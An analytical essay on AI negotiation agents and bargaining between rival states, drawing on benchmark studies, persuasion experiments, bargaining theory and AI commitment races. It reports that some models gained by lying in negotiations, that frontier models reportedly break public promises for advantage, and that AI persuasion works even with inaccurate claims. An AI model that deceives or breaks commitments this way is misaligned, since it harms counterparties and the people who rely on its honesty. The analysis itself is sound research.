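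Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided the problem of differing opponents by having 13 models bargain with the same simulated counterpart. Each model negotiated a price 1,800 times. These were its average shares of the surplus in the cases where a deal was possible:

- Claude Opus 4.6: 69%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 66%
- Gemma 4 31B: 64%
- GPT-5.5: 61%
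- A fixed rule that gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer: 39%
- GPT-4o-mini: 19%

GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, did far worse than the other models and worse than the fixed rule. But among the newer models, the ranking does not follow general ability. Opus 4.7 got less than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small Google model that anyone can download, beat GPT-5.5. A country or company with the best AI overall could therefore have a much smaller lead in bargaining than in general ability, or no lead at all, over a follower that picks its model carefully.

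Followers can also improve a weak model by building software around it. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) added one module that tracks what the other side seems to want and another that plans each round. In negotiations over several issues, this lifted Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 from twelfth to seventh among 13 models. The best models gained little, perhaps because they already reasoned this way unaided.

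### Knowing what the other side wants

In bargaining theory, a party that makes the offers and knows what the other side would accept can take more. Some AI agents failed to do this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Salesforce. Two copies of the same model negotiated the sale of a car and had to settle ten terms, including the price, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

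When neither side had the list, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446 on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal. When only the seller had it, the buyer's score rose to 0.719, the seller's fell to 0.402, and the share of talks ending without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. When only the buyer had the list, neither score changed much.

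The informed agents understood the lists, since they named the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly in their written reasoning. Sellers then conceded what buyers wanted but asked for too little in return. The final price depended more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring agents to write down what they would ask for in exchange for each concession did not help.

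Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on newer models and got a more mixed result. They first measured how far each model fell short of a near-optimal strategy computed for their simulator. Then they gave the models the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit price, urgency and attitude. This closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, but telling it the true values closed the gap entirely. GPT-4o-mini could hardly use even the true values.

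So newer models can exploit a secret about a single price if they know it for certain, but they may make poor use of a probability, which is what a forecasting tool usually supplies. A leader that connected a good forecaster to a good negotiating agent might therefore gain much less than the theory suggests. All 13 models also got less from counterparts whose messages gave honest clues about their attitude than from those whose messages gave little away, partly because friendly words led the models to concede too much.

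### Persuasion

A party can also improve its terms by changing what others believe, and AI is already better at this than very good humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human trying to change their minds. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

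The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

These people had no stake in resisting, whereas a negotiator expects the other side to argue its own case. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested. A follower's diplomats could also insist on short messages and time to check them, which would remove much of the AI's advantage. AI persuasion may be more useful on voters or legislators who have to approve an agreement. Most of the effect fades within months (from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers recontacted),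 but a ratification vote can happen sooner.

### From bicycles to states

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and none involved a government. The participants most like diplomats were MBA students who had just taken a negotiation course. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had them bargain with GPT-5, which took 60.3% of the surplus when they negotiated the price of a property. When they negotiated a job offer with several terms, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly different from an even split, but they had just had extra training in that kind of negotiation. Treaties usually cover many issues, so the job-offer result is probably the better guide to them, although it comes from only 40 negotiations.

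Governments have advisers who would read an agreement before anyone signed it. Liang and Xu left out such checks to see what the models would do alone. Advisers would catch an agreement that loses money, but they might not catch one that is only 10% worse than it could have been, because they never see the agreement a better negotiator would have reached.

States also negotiate with each other repeatedly. In *PieArena*, models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly larger shares, as did models that an AI judge gave worse reputations. Each effect was about two percentage points for a typical difference between models. A state that bargained this way would gain a little in one negotiation, but it would do worse in later ones because others would trust it less.

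The biggest difference is what happens if talks fail. In the studies by Liang and Xu and by Zhang and colleagues, no deal was worth zero to both sides, and nobody in any of the experiments could use force. Some models also handle bargaining power badly. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate over a house, with the seller accepting no less than $225,000 and the buyer paying no more than $235,000. Even when only the buyer had a good alternative, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000, the worst price the buyer could accept. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only small models that are now old. The newer models in Liang and Xu's study did respond to bargaining power, though less than theory predicts. An impatient buyer that should have got 13% of the profit got 40%.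 A government with strong bargaining power would be unlikely to leave its use to the agent's default behavior.

The basic model of bargaining gives an idea of how much a state could gain from skill alone. With a stake of 100, the leader could expect 50 from a fight and the follower 25, which left a surplus of 25 to bargain over. If the leader took 60.3% of that surplus, as GPT-5 did from the students, it would get 65 instead of the 62.5 it would get from an even split. Even taking the whole surplus would get it only 75. If a tool raised the leader's chance of winning a fight to 0.75, the leader would get 77.5 while bargaining no better than the follower.

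Negotiating skill matters more when a fight would do more damage. If each side lost 40 by fighting, the leader could expect only 20 from a fight and the follower nothing, which would leave 80 to bargain over. The same 60.3% share would then give the leader about 8 more than an even split, and the follower about 8 less.

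## If both sides have the tools, do they gain or cancel out?

A bargaining tool can win its owner a larger share of a deal, or it can find a deal that is worth more in total. The difference matters most when both sides have the tool. Suppose better haggling moves 5 units from the other side's share to the tool owner's. If both sides haggle better, the effects cancel, and each side gets its old share minus what it paid for the tool. But a tool that finds 20 units of new value still finds them when both sides have it.

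Haggling skill seems to cancel out between AI agents. When Liang and Xu upgraded both agents from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, the buyer's share of the profit moved by only 4 points, less than when they upgraded either one alone. For people with real money at stake, the best substitute is evidence about lawyers, an older kind of bargaining aid.

### Lawyers on both sides

From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey sent pay disputes between towns and their police and firefighters to final-offer arbitration. Each side named a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to pick one of the two without compromise. Either side could hire a lawyer. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, collected 814 of these cases:

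| Who had a lawyer | Employer won | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 41% | 61 |
| Union only | 19% | 253 |
| Employer only | 71% | 79 |
| Both sides | 45% | 421 |

After adjusting for the offers each side made, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that hiring a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points if the opponent had none. But when both sides had lawyers, employers won about as often as when neither did, and the difference could be due to chance.

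Both sides kept hiring lawyers because each was better off with one, whatever the other did. Hiring a lawyer could raise an employer's chances of winning from 41% to 71% if the union had none, and from 19% to 45% if the union had one. A lawyer cost a union about $5,000 a case and an employer up to $15,000, and a gain in pay for as few as 5 to 10 officers would cover the fees. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would have saved money by agreeing to do without lawyers, but each had reason to break such an agreement.

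The employers took years to catch up. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% in the early 1990s, and by 1995 each side was hiring one about 90% of the time. Over the whole period, unions had lawyers in 83% of cases and employers in only 62%, which helps explain why employers won 39% of cases. The employers could have hired lawyers sooner. They may have been slow to see that going without one hurt their chances, or they may have held back hoping the unions would too. Early adopters can therefore keep an advantage for years, even with a tool that anyone could buy.

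Nobody assigned lawyers at random, and lawyers who turn down weak cases would look more effective than they are. This matters less in pay disputes, because a lawyer can strengthen a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. Ashenfelter and colleagues also found the pattern in court-run arbitration in Pittsburgh, where plaintiffs received 60% of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer and 65% when both did. Paying the lawyer the usual third of the award reduced that 65% to 43%.

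The lawyers did some good at first. From 1978 to 1983, employers with lawyers offered pay rises about 0.6 percentage points higher than employers without them, probably because the lawyers had a better idea of what an arbitrator would accept. The effect later disappeared. An AI forecaster might similarly help a government with unrealistic hopes, even if the other side had a forecaster too.

AI advice costs far less than a lawyer, so if the two sides' tools cancel out, they might waste very little money. But each side chooses how much to spend, and in Ashenfelter and colleagues' model, a side that gets better results by spending more keeps spending until an extra dollar brings in only a dollar. If more computing always bought slightly better arguments, two rivals could spend heavily without either gaining an advantage. Some union contracts avoid this kind of escalation with a fast form of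 arbitration that usually bars lawyers. A ban on AI advisers would be harder to enforce because, unlike a lawyer, an AI adviser doesn't have to appear at the hearing.

A pay rise is also a single number, so an adviser has little room to find a deal that is better for both sides. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that lawyers could increase a deal's total value when the parties have several issues to settle.

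### Improving a deal after the price is fixed

An AI system that works for both sides can do this too. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. For some pairs, the agreement they reached was final, while for the others, an AI intermediary based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence. It proposed a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

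Both people accepted the AI intermediary's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. The AI mostly added payment dates, arrangements for transferring the domain and assurances about it, which people had rarely thought to include. People who had the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't.

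The timing gives people a reason to be open. Suppose the buyer needs the domain urgently for a product launch. Before they agree on a price, the buyer hides this because the seller would ask for more. Once the price is fixed, the seller can't use the deadline to raise it, so the buyer can safely mention the deadline. The seller may also have been hiding a wish to sell quickly. Either of them can refuse a bad new proposal and keep the old deal.

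Yang and Nyarko cite an earlier experiment in which suppliers knew where a buyer would most like a project built. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location before an auction for the contract, but 94% of winners recommended it afterwards. In 1985, the economist Howard Raiffa proposed improving deals after they were signed, but researchers' software for doing this did poorly. In one study, 163 pairs reached agreements that they could have improved, but only 21 improved them. The pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas the AI intermediary drafted the changes and asked each side for a yes or no.

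The trial did not measure how much the new terms were worth. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention, or from hearing that a proposal was good for both sides. The instructions also told people that they were not competing with their partner for the bonus, which would make people more willing to share private information.

Governments would risk more by being open, because they usually negotiate with each other again. A state that admits to a fuel shortage after signing one treaty may get worse terms in the next. The method also doesn't change the original price, so a leader that has already won very good terms keeps them. The follower can still gain from the additions, and because it can refuse them, it can't do worse than the deal it has signed.

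### People who don't take the advice

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave everyone in a negotiation the same AI help. Their 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each colour was worth a different amount to each player. Every group played three games: one with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with an AI coach that commented on moves players had planned, and one with an AI delegate that players could hand their turns to. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash filled all three roles, and players could ignore it.

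In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain. The delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, the coach by 2.6 and the adviser by 0.6. Even the delegate's effect is uncertain (p = 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons).

Trades that began with the adviser's help created 3.20 units of joint gain on average, compared with 2.68 for trades that players in the same games came up with on their own. But players asked for its help with only 55% of their offers and changed 29% of the suggestions they got, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. The AI took about ten seconds of each one-minute turn, so some players may have been in a hurry. When asked which they would use again, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the delegate.

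The delegates didn't seem to exploit anyone. Players who made all their own offers in the delegate games earned slightly more than those who used the delegate, and more than people in the games without AI. Zhu, Thain and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because better players preferred to play unaided. Governments will probably want to approve every concession themselves, so they may lose some of the joint gains their tools could find, much as the players with advisers did.

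### When both sides know everything

If a leader and a follower both had excellent forecasting tools, each would know what the other wanted and would accept. In theory, they should always find a good deal. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten recent AI models, mostly by having each one negotiate with copies of itself.

In one setting, two agents swapped units of two resources. In a conversation between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, agents that knew nothing about each other's preferences swapped one unit for one and got half of the possible gains. When they knew which resource the other preferred, they swapped two for two and got all of the possible gains. When they knew exactly how much the other valued each resource, one agent asked for two units in exchange for one. The other still came out ahead and accepted, but the total gain fell to 75% of the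 maximum.

That conversation is not typical of Sonnet 5, which usually did better with exact values, averaging 86% of the possible gains instead of 72%. But GPT-6 Sol fell from 98% to 91%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse. With ten resources instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact values, probably because finding a good trade was much harder. Treaties with many clauses may be more like the ten-resource version.

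The worst failures came in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. When the traders knew everyone's exact values, sellers asked for more and, with most models, buyers offered less. Nobody could revise a price, so many profitable sales fell through. Opus 5.5's gains dropped from 95% of the maximum to 64%, and Grok 4.7's from 97% to 62%.

Equal knowledge didn't produce equal shares either. When two copies of GPT-5.1 knew each other's limits and could exchange only one offer and one reply, the seller took 97% of the gains if it made the offer and 0.4% if the buyer did. With six messages, the seller's shares were 75% and 33%. As in the earlier ultimatums, the right to make the last offer mattered more than information.

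Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator, which proposed a trade that both agents could accept or refuse. In tests with four models, on markets where direct negotiation worked better without exact values, the mediator did best when it had those values and came close to the maximum. This favours telling exact values to a neutral party rather than to each other. But the experimenters gave the mediator the true values, and a real mediator would have to ask the parties, who could lie.

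### The limit on any mediator

In 1983 two economists proved that this problem has no complete solution. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what it is worth to them, but to the other side this value is a random draw from a known range. The draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale makes sense. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

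- Each side does best by reporting its value truthfully, provided the other does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- No outsider contributes money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The theorem also covers haggling and every other procedure in which people bluff, because a mediator could produce the same result from honest answers. The mediator would ask both sides for their values in confidence, then bluff for them exactly as they would have done themselves. Neither side would have a reason to lie to the mediator.

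Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A buyer has no reason to understate its value if the price doesn't depend on what it reports. The mediator could therefore charge the buyer the seller's value and, for the same reason, pay the seller the buyer's value. If the object is worth 40 to the seller and 70 to the buyer, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and somebody has to supply the missing 30, which equals the entire gain from the sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure with a smaller average subsidy can make every worthwhile sale happen.

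Without a subsidy, some deals that would benefit both sides must fail. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average possible gain in this example is about 16.7 points, and the best procedure achieves about 14.1, or 84% of it. Under that procedure, the object changes hands only if the buyer values it at least 25 points more than the seller does.

A simple game reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. A seller who values the item at 40 does best to ask for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 does best to offer about 48, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 20. If the buyer values it at 70, the buyer offers 55 and they trade at about 53. Players of this game miss 44% of the worthwhile sales but lose only 16% of the possible gains, because the missed sales are the least valuable ones.

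Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, point out that even fixing the price at 50 achieves 75% of the possible gains here, so the best conceivable mediator would add only 9 percentage points. Private information can cause larger losses in less favourable cases, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best procedure always achieves at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee holds for every case. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends this result to a broad class of markets with many goods and traders.

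These figures assume that the mediator wants to help. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out what a profit-maximizing broker would do if the two sides could trade only through it. In the same example, it would allow a sale only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 50. By their formulas, the total gain falls from 14.1 to 8.3 on the scale of 100, and the broker keeps half of the 8.3. The buyer and seller together get less than a third of what the best procedure would give them. A leader that owned the only trusted AI mediator could be in the broker's position.

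### What proof would change

The theorem assumes that the two sides can't prove what the object is worth to them. But if an AI auditor could verify both values from private records, the mediator could arrange every worthwhile sale at a price between the two values, and nobody would have to pay the parties to be honest.

Proving what a deal is worth to you is less attractive when the other side doesn't do the same. Suppose an auditor confirms that the object is worth 40 to the seller, while the buyer's value remains secret and could be anything from 0 to 100. The only price at which every worthwhile sale happens is 40, which leaves the seller with no gain. If the seller names a price instead, it will ask for 70 and gain 9 on average, but the two sides together lose a quarter of the possible gains. A follower that discloses its private information to a leader that discloses nothing shouldn't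 expect much of the value this creates.

The option to prove something can also hurt those who don't use it, though nobody is worse off in the earlier example of the single offer. There, the leader offered 15, gambling that the follower was weak enough to accept it. If a tough follower can prove that it needs 35, the leader offers it 35 and the fights stop. A weak follower still gets 15.

But when the weak follower would settle for 25, the leader used to offer everyone 35 to avoid a fight. Now it can demand proof that a follower is tough before offering that much. A tough follower will provide the proof, so the leader infers that any follower who doesn't is weak and offers it 25. The weak follower loses 10 even though nobody has inspected its records.

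Auditors can check fuel stocks, factory output and production costs, but they can't easily check how badly a government wants a province or how many casualties it would tolerate. An auditor could read the instructions a government gives its AI delegate, but a government that expected this would write them with the auditor in mind.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade*, a theoretical paper, lists several other ways around the theorem from earlier research. The losses disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and two parties can sometimes trade efficiently if the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party covers any mismatch in the payments. Neither would help much between two hostile states with no such third party.

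Both sides may gain more by finding new value. If reliable monitoring made the object worth 100 more to every possible buyer, a price of 100 would suit both sides, whatever each kept secret. The theorem also takes the deal as given, so it doesn't limit the gains from terms nobody had thought of, like those Yang and Nyarko's intermediary added.

### Why equal tools can leave unequal shares

In New Jersey, employers won 45% of cases when both sides had lawyers, and they also won fewer than half when neither side did. Equal representation restored the old balance, which favoured the unions.

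The same happens in the basic bargaining model, where an even split of the surplus gave the leader 62.5 and the follower 37.5. If both get a tool that finds 20 units of new value, each gains 10, and the leader stays 25 ahead because its reservation value is 25 higher. If the tool found 200 units, the leader would still be 25 ahead, but the gap would matter less to the follower.

Giving both sides forecasting tools can help followers with good alternatives to a deal and hurt those with poor ones. Suppose again that a follower is equally likely to be tough, with a reservation value of 35, or weak, with one of 15. If these values are secret, the follower might get 37.5 whether it is tough or weak. If both sides have tools that reveal everything and they split the surplus evenly, a tough follower gets 42.5 and a weak one 32.5. The leader still averages 62.5.

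The same tool may also be worth more to the side with more to use it on. Planning software does more for a government with a thousand aircraft than for one with fifty. Suppose both sides get the software, and it raises the leader's chance of winning a fight from 0.6 to 0.7 and finds 20 units of new value in a deal. The reservation values become 60 and 15, and an even split of the surplus gives the leader 82.5 and the follower 37.5. The follower already had 37.5 before either side had the software, so the leader gets all of the new value. If the software raised the leader's chance above 0.7, the follower would be worse off than if neither side had it.

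## Is there an advantage in being able to commit first?

A bargainer can win better terms by giving up the freedom to compromise. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can swear never to pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe this, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) suggests an enforceable bet with a third party, in which the buyer forfeits $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth. A seller who sees the bet can only sell for $16,000 or keep the house.

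Schelling then imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes a promise absolutely binding. If two people there know what each other would accept, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If they bargain by letter, two firm offers can cross in the post, and there is no sale because neither person can give way. If only some people can bind themselves this way, and everyone knows who they are, they have an advantage over the rest.

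Ordinary commitments are easier to escape. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and the third party might agree, since it collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Negotiators also commit themselves by stirring up union members or the public against any concession, or by taking instructions from a legislature that won't meet again in time to change them. Schelling observed that neither side can be entirely sure how strong such a commitment is.

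### How AI could make commitments checkable

Schelling described making a final offer through a messenger who has already gone too far to receive new instructions. A government could do the same with an AI delegate by writing its instructions, letting a rival inspect them, and starting the delegate on hardware that locks out both sides until the talks end. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a similar example of a credible commitment, in which an AI system hands over to subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. The agenda comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems.

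An AI model's promise is not enough to make a commitment credible, because frontier models easily break public promises when it serves their interests, according to *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026). Reading a model's instructions doesn't reliably show what it will do either. Ordinary code is easier to check. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write strategies as Python programs, which regulators or automated theorem-provers could examine. A ten-line program that rejects every offer below 70 is easy to understand, but a rival still has to confirm that this program, and no other, will decide which offers are accepted.

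The leader can't keep all of this technology to itself, because a commitment has no effect on a follower that can't see it. The leader would have to give the follower some way to inspect the delegate, while keeping the ability to build one to itself. The follower might prefer not to look, since being known to be unreachable can protect it from commitments as well as threats. But this protects the follower only if it is already unreachable when the leader commits.

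A binding delegate can also turn a bluff into a real threat. In the basic model, the leader holds 62.5 of a stake of 100 and can expect only 50 from a fight, so it can't credibly threaten to start one. Suppose it hands the decision to a delegate that will fight unless the leader gets 74. The follower can expect only 25 from a fight, so it accepts the remaining 26, although the leader is no stronger than before. A follower that expected this could protect itself with a delegate that refuses all new demands, but only if it appointed that delegate before the leader appointed its own.

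### What the first commitment is worth

Suppose two parties are bargaining over a surplus of 100, and both get nothing if talks fail. A party that commits first to demanding 70 gets it, because the other prefers 30 to nothing. If both wait, they split the surplus evenly. If both commit to 70, their demands add up to 140, and they get nothing.

When only the leader can commit, it gets 70, the follower gets 30, and talks never fail. Now suppose that both gain the ability at once, and each has to decide without seeing what the other does. If one side commits with probability p, the other can expect:

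- from committing: 70 × (1 − p)
- from waiting: 30 × p + 50 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p = 0.4. If each side commits 40% of the time, neither can do better by committing more or less often. There is then a 16% chance that both commit, and each side's expected payoff is 42.

The follower gains from simultaneous access, because 42 is more than 30. The total falls from 100 to 84, and the leader bears more than the whole loss. Both would be better off if neither could commit, since each would then get 50. Larger demands make all of this more extreme:

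| Committed demand | Each side commits | Talks fail | Each side expects | Follower gets if only the leader can commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 | 40 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 | 30 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 | 10 |

Simultaneous access doesn't guarantee the follower these amounts. If both sides expect the leader to commit, perhaps because it always has, the follower's best reply is to wait, and the result is again 70 to 30. The 16% failure rate applies to rivals who have no shared expectation about who will yield.

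*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges) describes a similar model of AI developers. In a close race, each developer commits before it sees the other's choice, and they may clash. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other sees what the leader has done and adapts. Torges concludes that only a clear lead makes coordination close to certain. In this model, exclusive access is therefore the safest arrangement, but also the worst for the follower.

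Commitments do less damage when they sometimes fail. Suppose each one holds 20% of the time, and a party whose commitment fails goes back to ordinary bargaining. Both sides then try to commit every time, but talks fail only 4% of the time, and each side expects to get 48. If commitments hold 40% of the time, talks fail 16% of the time. That rate stays the same as commitments become more reliable, because each side then commits less often. So better commitment tools can leave both sides worse off, even when both have them.

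Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* proves a more general result about unreliable commitments. As both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that maximises a weighted product of the two sides' gains. Familiarity may also help. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models commitments that are strong because backing down carries a heavy penalty, and finds that bargainers who know each other well agree immediately.

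### Patience is a separate advantage

Making the first offer is worth much less than making the first commitment. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a cake. Either can refuse and make a counteroffer, but each round of delay makes the cake worth less to both. A party with a discount factor of 0.95 values a slice received next round at 95% of what it would be worth now, so a higher factor means more patience.

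The proposer offers the other party exactly what it could get by refusing, and the other party accepts at once. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, derives the first proposer's share, where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the other party's:

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If the leader's discount factor is 0.95 and the follower's is 0.8, a leader that proposes first gets 0.2 / 0.24, or about 83%, of the surplus. If the follower proposes first, the leader still gets 79%. Going first adds only 4 points, and nearly all of the leader's advantage comes from patience.

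Between equally patient parties, the first proposer gets a share of 1 / (1 + δ), which is 56% when both discount factors are 0.8 and 50.3% when both are 0.99. Discount factors rise towards 1 as offers speed up, because less time passes between them, so AI delegates that exchanged offers every second would leave the first proposer almost no advantage. The more patient side would keep its advantage. If the leader and follower in the earlier example made offers faster and faster while their daily discount rates stayed the same, the leader's share would approach about 81%, whoever made the first offer.

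Patience doesn't help against a demand that can't change. A follower that could wait for years would still get 30 from a delegate that can never accept less than 70. A government can be patient without good AI if it has full warehouses, sound finances or no election soon, but committing quickly and convincingly depends on AI tools. A patient follower might therefore do well in ordinary talks with a leader but badly once the leader can bind itself.

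### The race to commit

If the first side to commit wins, each side has a reason to commit before it has thought the matter through. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warned that AI systems that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences could want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too early could end in disaster. Kokotajlo described these as strong claims, weakly held.

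DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands during the delay, like Schelling's letters crossing in the post. Faster verification would shorten the delay, but a party might not want it. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an agent may deliberately cut itself off from information until it can make a sophisticated commitment, to show its rival that committing early won't influence it. If both agents do this, each commits without knowing what the other has done.

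More intelligence may not solve the problem. Torges argues that two very capable systems could still disagree about what counts as an acceptable offer, especially if different developers trained them. They could try to agree on a standard of fairness first, but each standard favours one side, so they would have to bargain over the standard too. The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally relied on each side refusing to simulate the other until it had committed. Its author withdrew that argument in April 2025 after finding a potentially fatal flaw.

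There is little evidence about how real AI systems behave. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports only initial tests of whether models will unwisely make commitments that rule out better options later, and notes that the group has very limited capacity for this work.

### Ways to avoid a breakdown

One remedy is a conditional commitment, such as demanding 60% unless the rival has already made an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni points out that a rival who can read this condition has a reason to make a high demand, since it knows the party that set the condition will back down. Each party may therefore prefer to leave the condition out.

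A follower could instead bind itself to refuse unfair demands some of the time. Suppose it considers an even split fair and the leader demands 70 out of 100. If the follower accepts only 70% of the time, the leader can expect 49 and does better by asking for 50. If the leader thinks its fair share is 55, the follower can accept 90% of the time, which gives the leader an expected 49.5, still slightly less than 50. A small disagreement about fairness then causes only a small risk of failure. But the follower does have to refuse sometimes, and each time it refuses a 70 to 30 split, it gives up the 30 it would have received.

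Programs that can read each other offer a stronger guarantee. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither owner could do better by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. In the example with a surplus of 100, both sides could submit the same program, which asks for 50 if the other program is identical and otherwise demands 70. Both then get 50. A party that submits a different program gets at most 30, so neither has a reason to switch.

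A trivial difference in wording would make two such programs clash. Researchers have since designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate too, but code analysis is hard to do well. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which the best-placed programs ignored their opponents' code. AI has since improved on this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's language models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. Programs may not need to see everything, either. In prisoner's dilemma experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation increased as programs learned more about each other.

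Parties that can read each other's code still have to settle which deal to make, because programs that split the surplus 65 to 35 can be just as stable as programs that split it evenly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting for people who prefer different times. Each assistant thinks the other will probably give way to a fixed demand, so both make fixed demands and the meeting never happens. Both people would have preferred a third time to no meeting.

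DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each program include a renegotiation step. The programs first compute what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result would be wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they adopt that improvement. Otherwise, they follow the original plans. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.

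DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a party never expects to do worse by accepting a fallback that gives each side the least it could get from any efficient deal. In the example, where the only possible demands are 50 and 70, this fallback gives each side 30. If each side still commits 40% of the time, the fallback raises each side's expected payoff from 42 to 46.8.

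But making a clash less damaging also makes it more tempting to commit. With the fallback in place, committing to 70 is never worse than waiting, and it is better whenever the other side might wait. If both sides commit every time, each gets 30, less than the 42 each could expect with no fallback. Renegotiation helps only if the parties don't raise their demands because of it, and how to ensure this is an open question in DiGiovanni's agenda. An even split would be a better fallback for both sides, but the leader could hold out for 60 to 40, and they would be bargaining again.

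The agenda describes two other safe Pareto improvements. The first is simulated conflict, in which the parties agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the basic model, a lottery with the same odds as the war would give the leader 60 on average and the follower 40, instead of 50 and 25. The second is a surrogate goal, an idea that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. A government might make its delegate care slightly more about a worthless file than about a power station. An adversary would then threaten the file, and nobody would be hurt if the adversary carried out the threat.

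These remedies make different demands on the two sides' tools:

| Remedy | What the tools must do |
|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | Detect the other side's commitment before one's own becomes final |
| Refusing unfair demands some of the time | Bind the follower to its odds of refusing, and prove those odds to the leader before it fixes its demand |
| Programs that read each other | Show each side the exact program that will run, and predict how it will behave |
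| Renegotiation | Let each side read the other's program, including what it would have demanded with no fallback |
| Simulated conflict | Produce a simulation that both sides trust, and bind the loser to accept the result |
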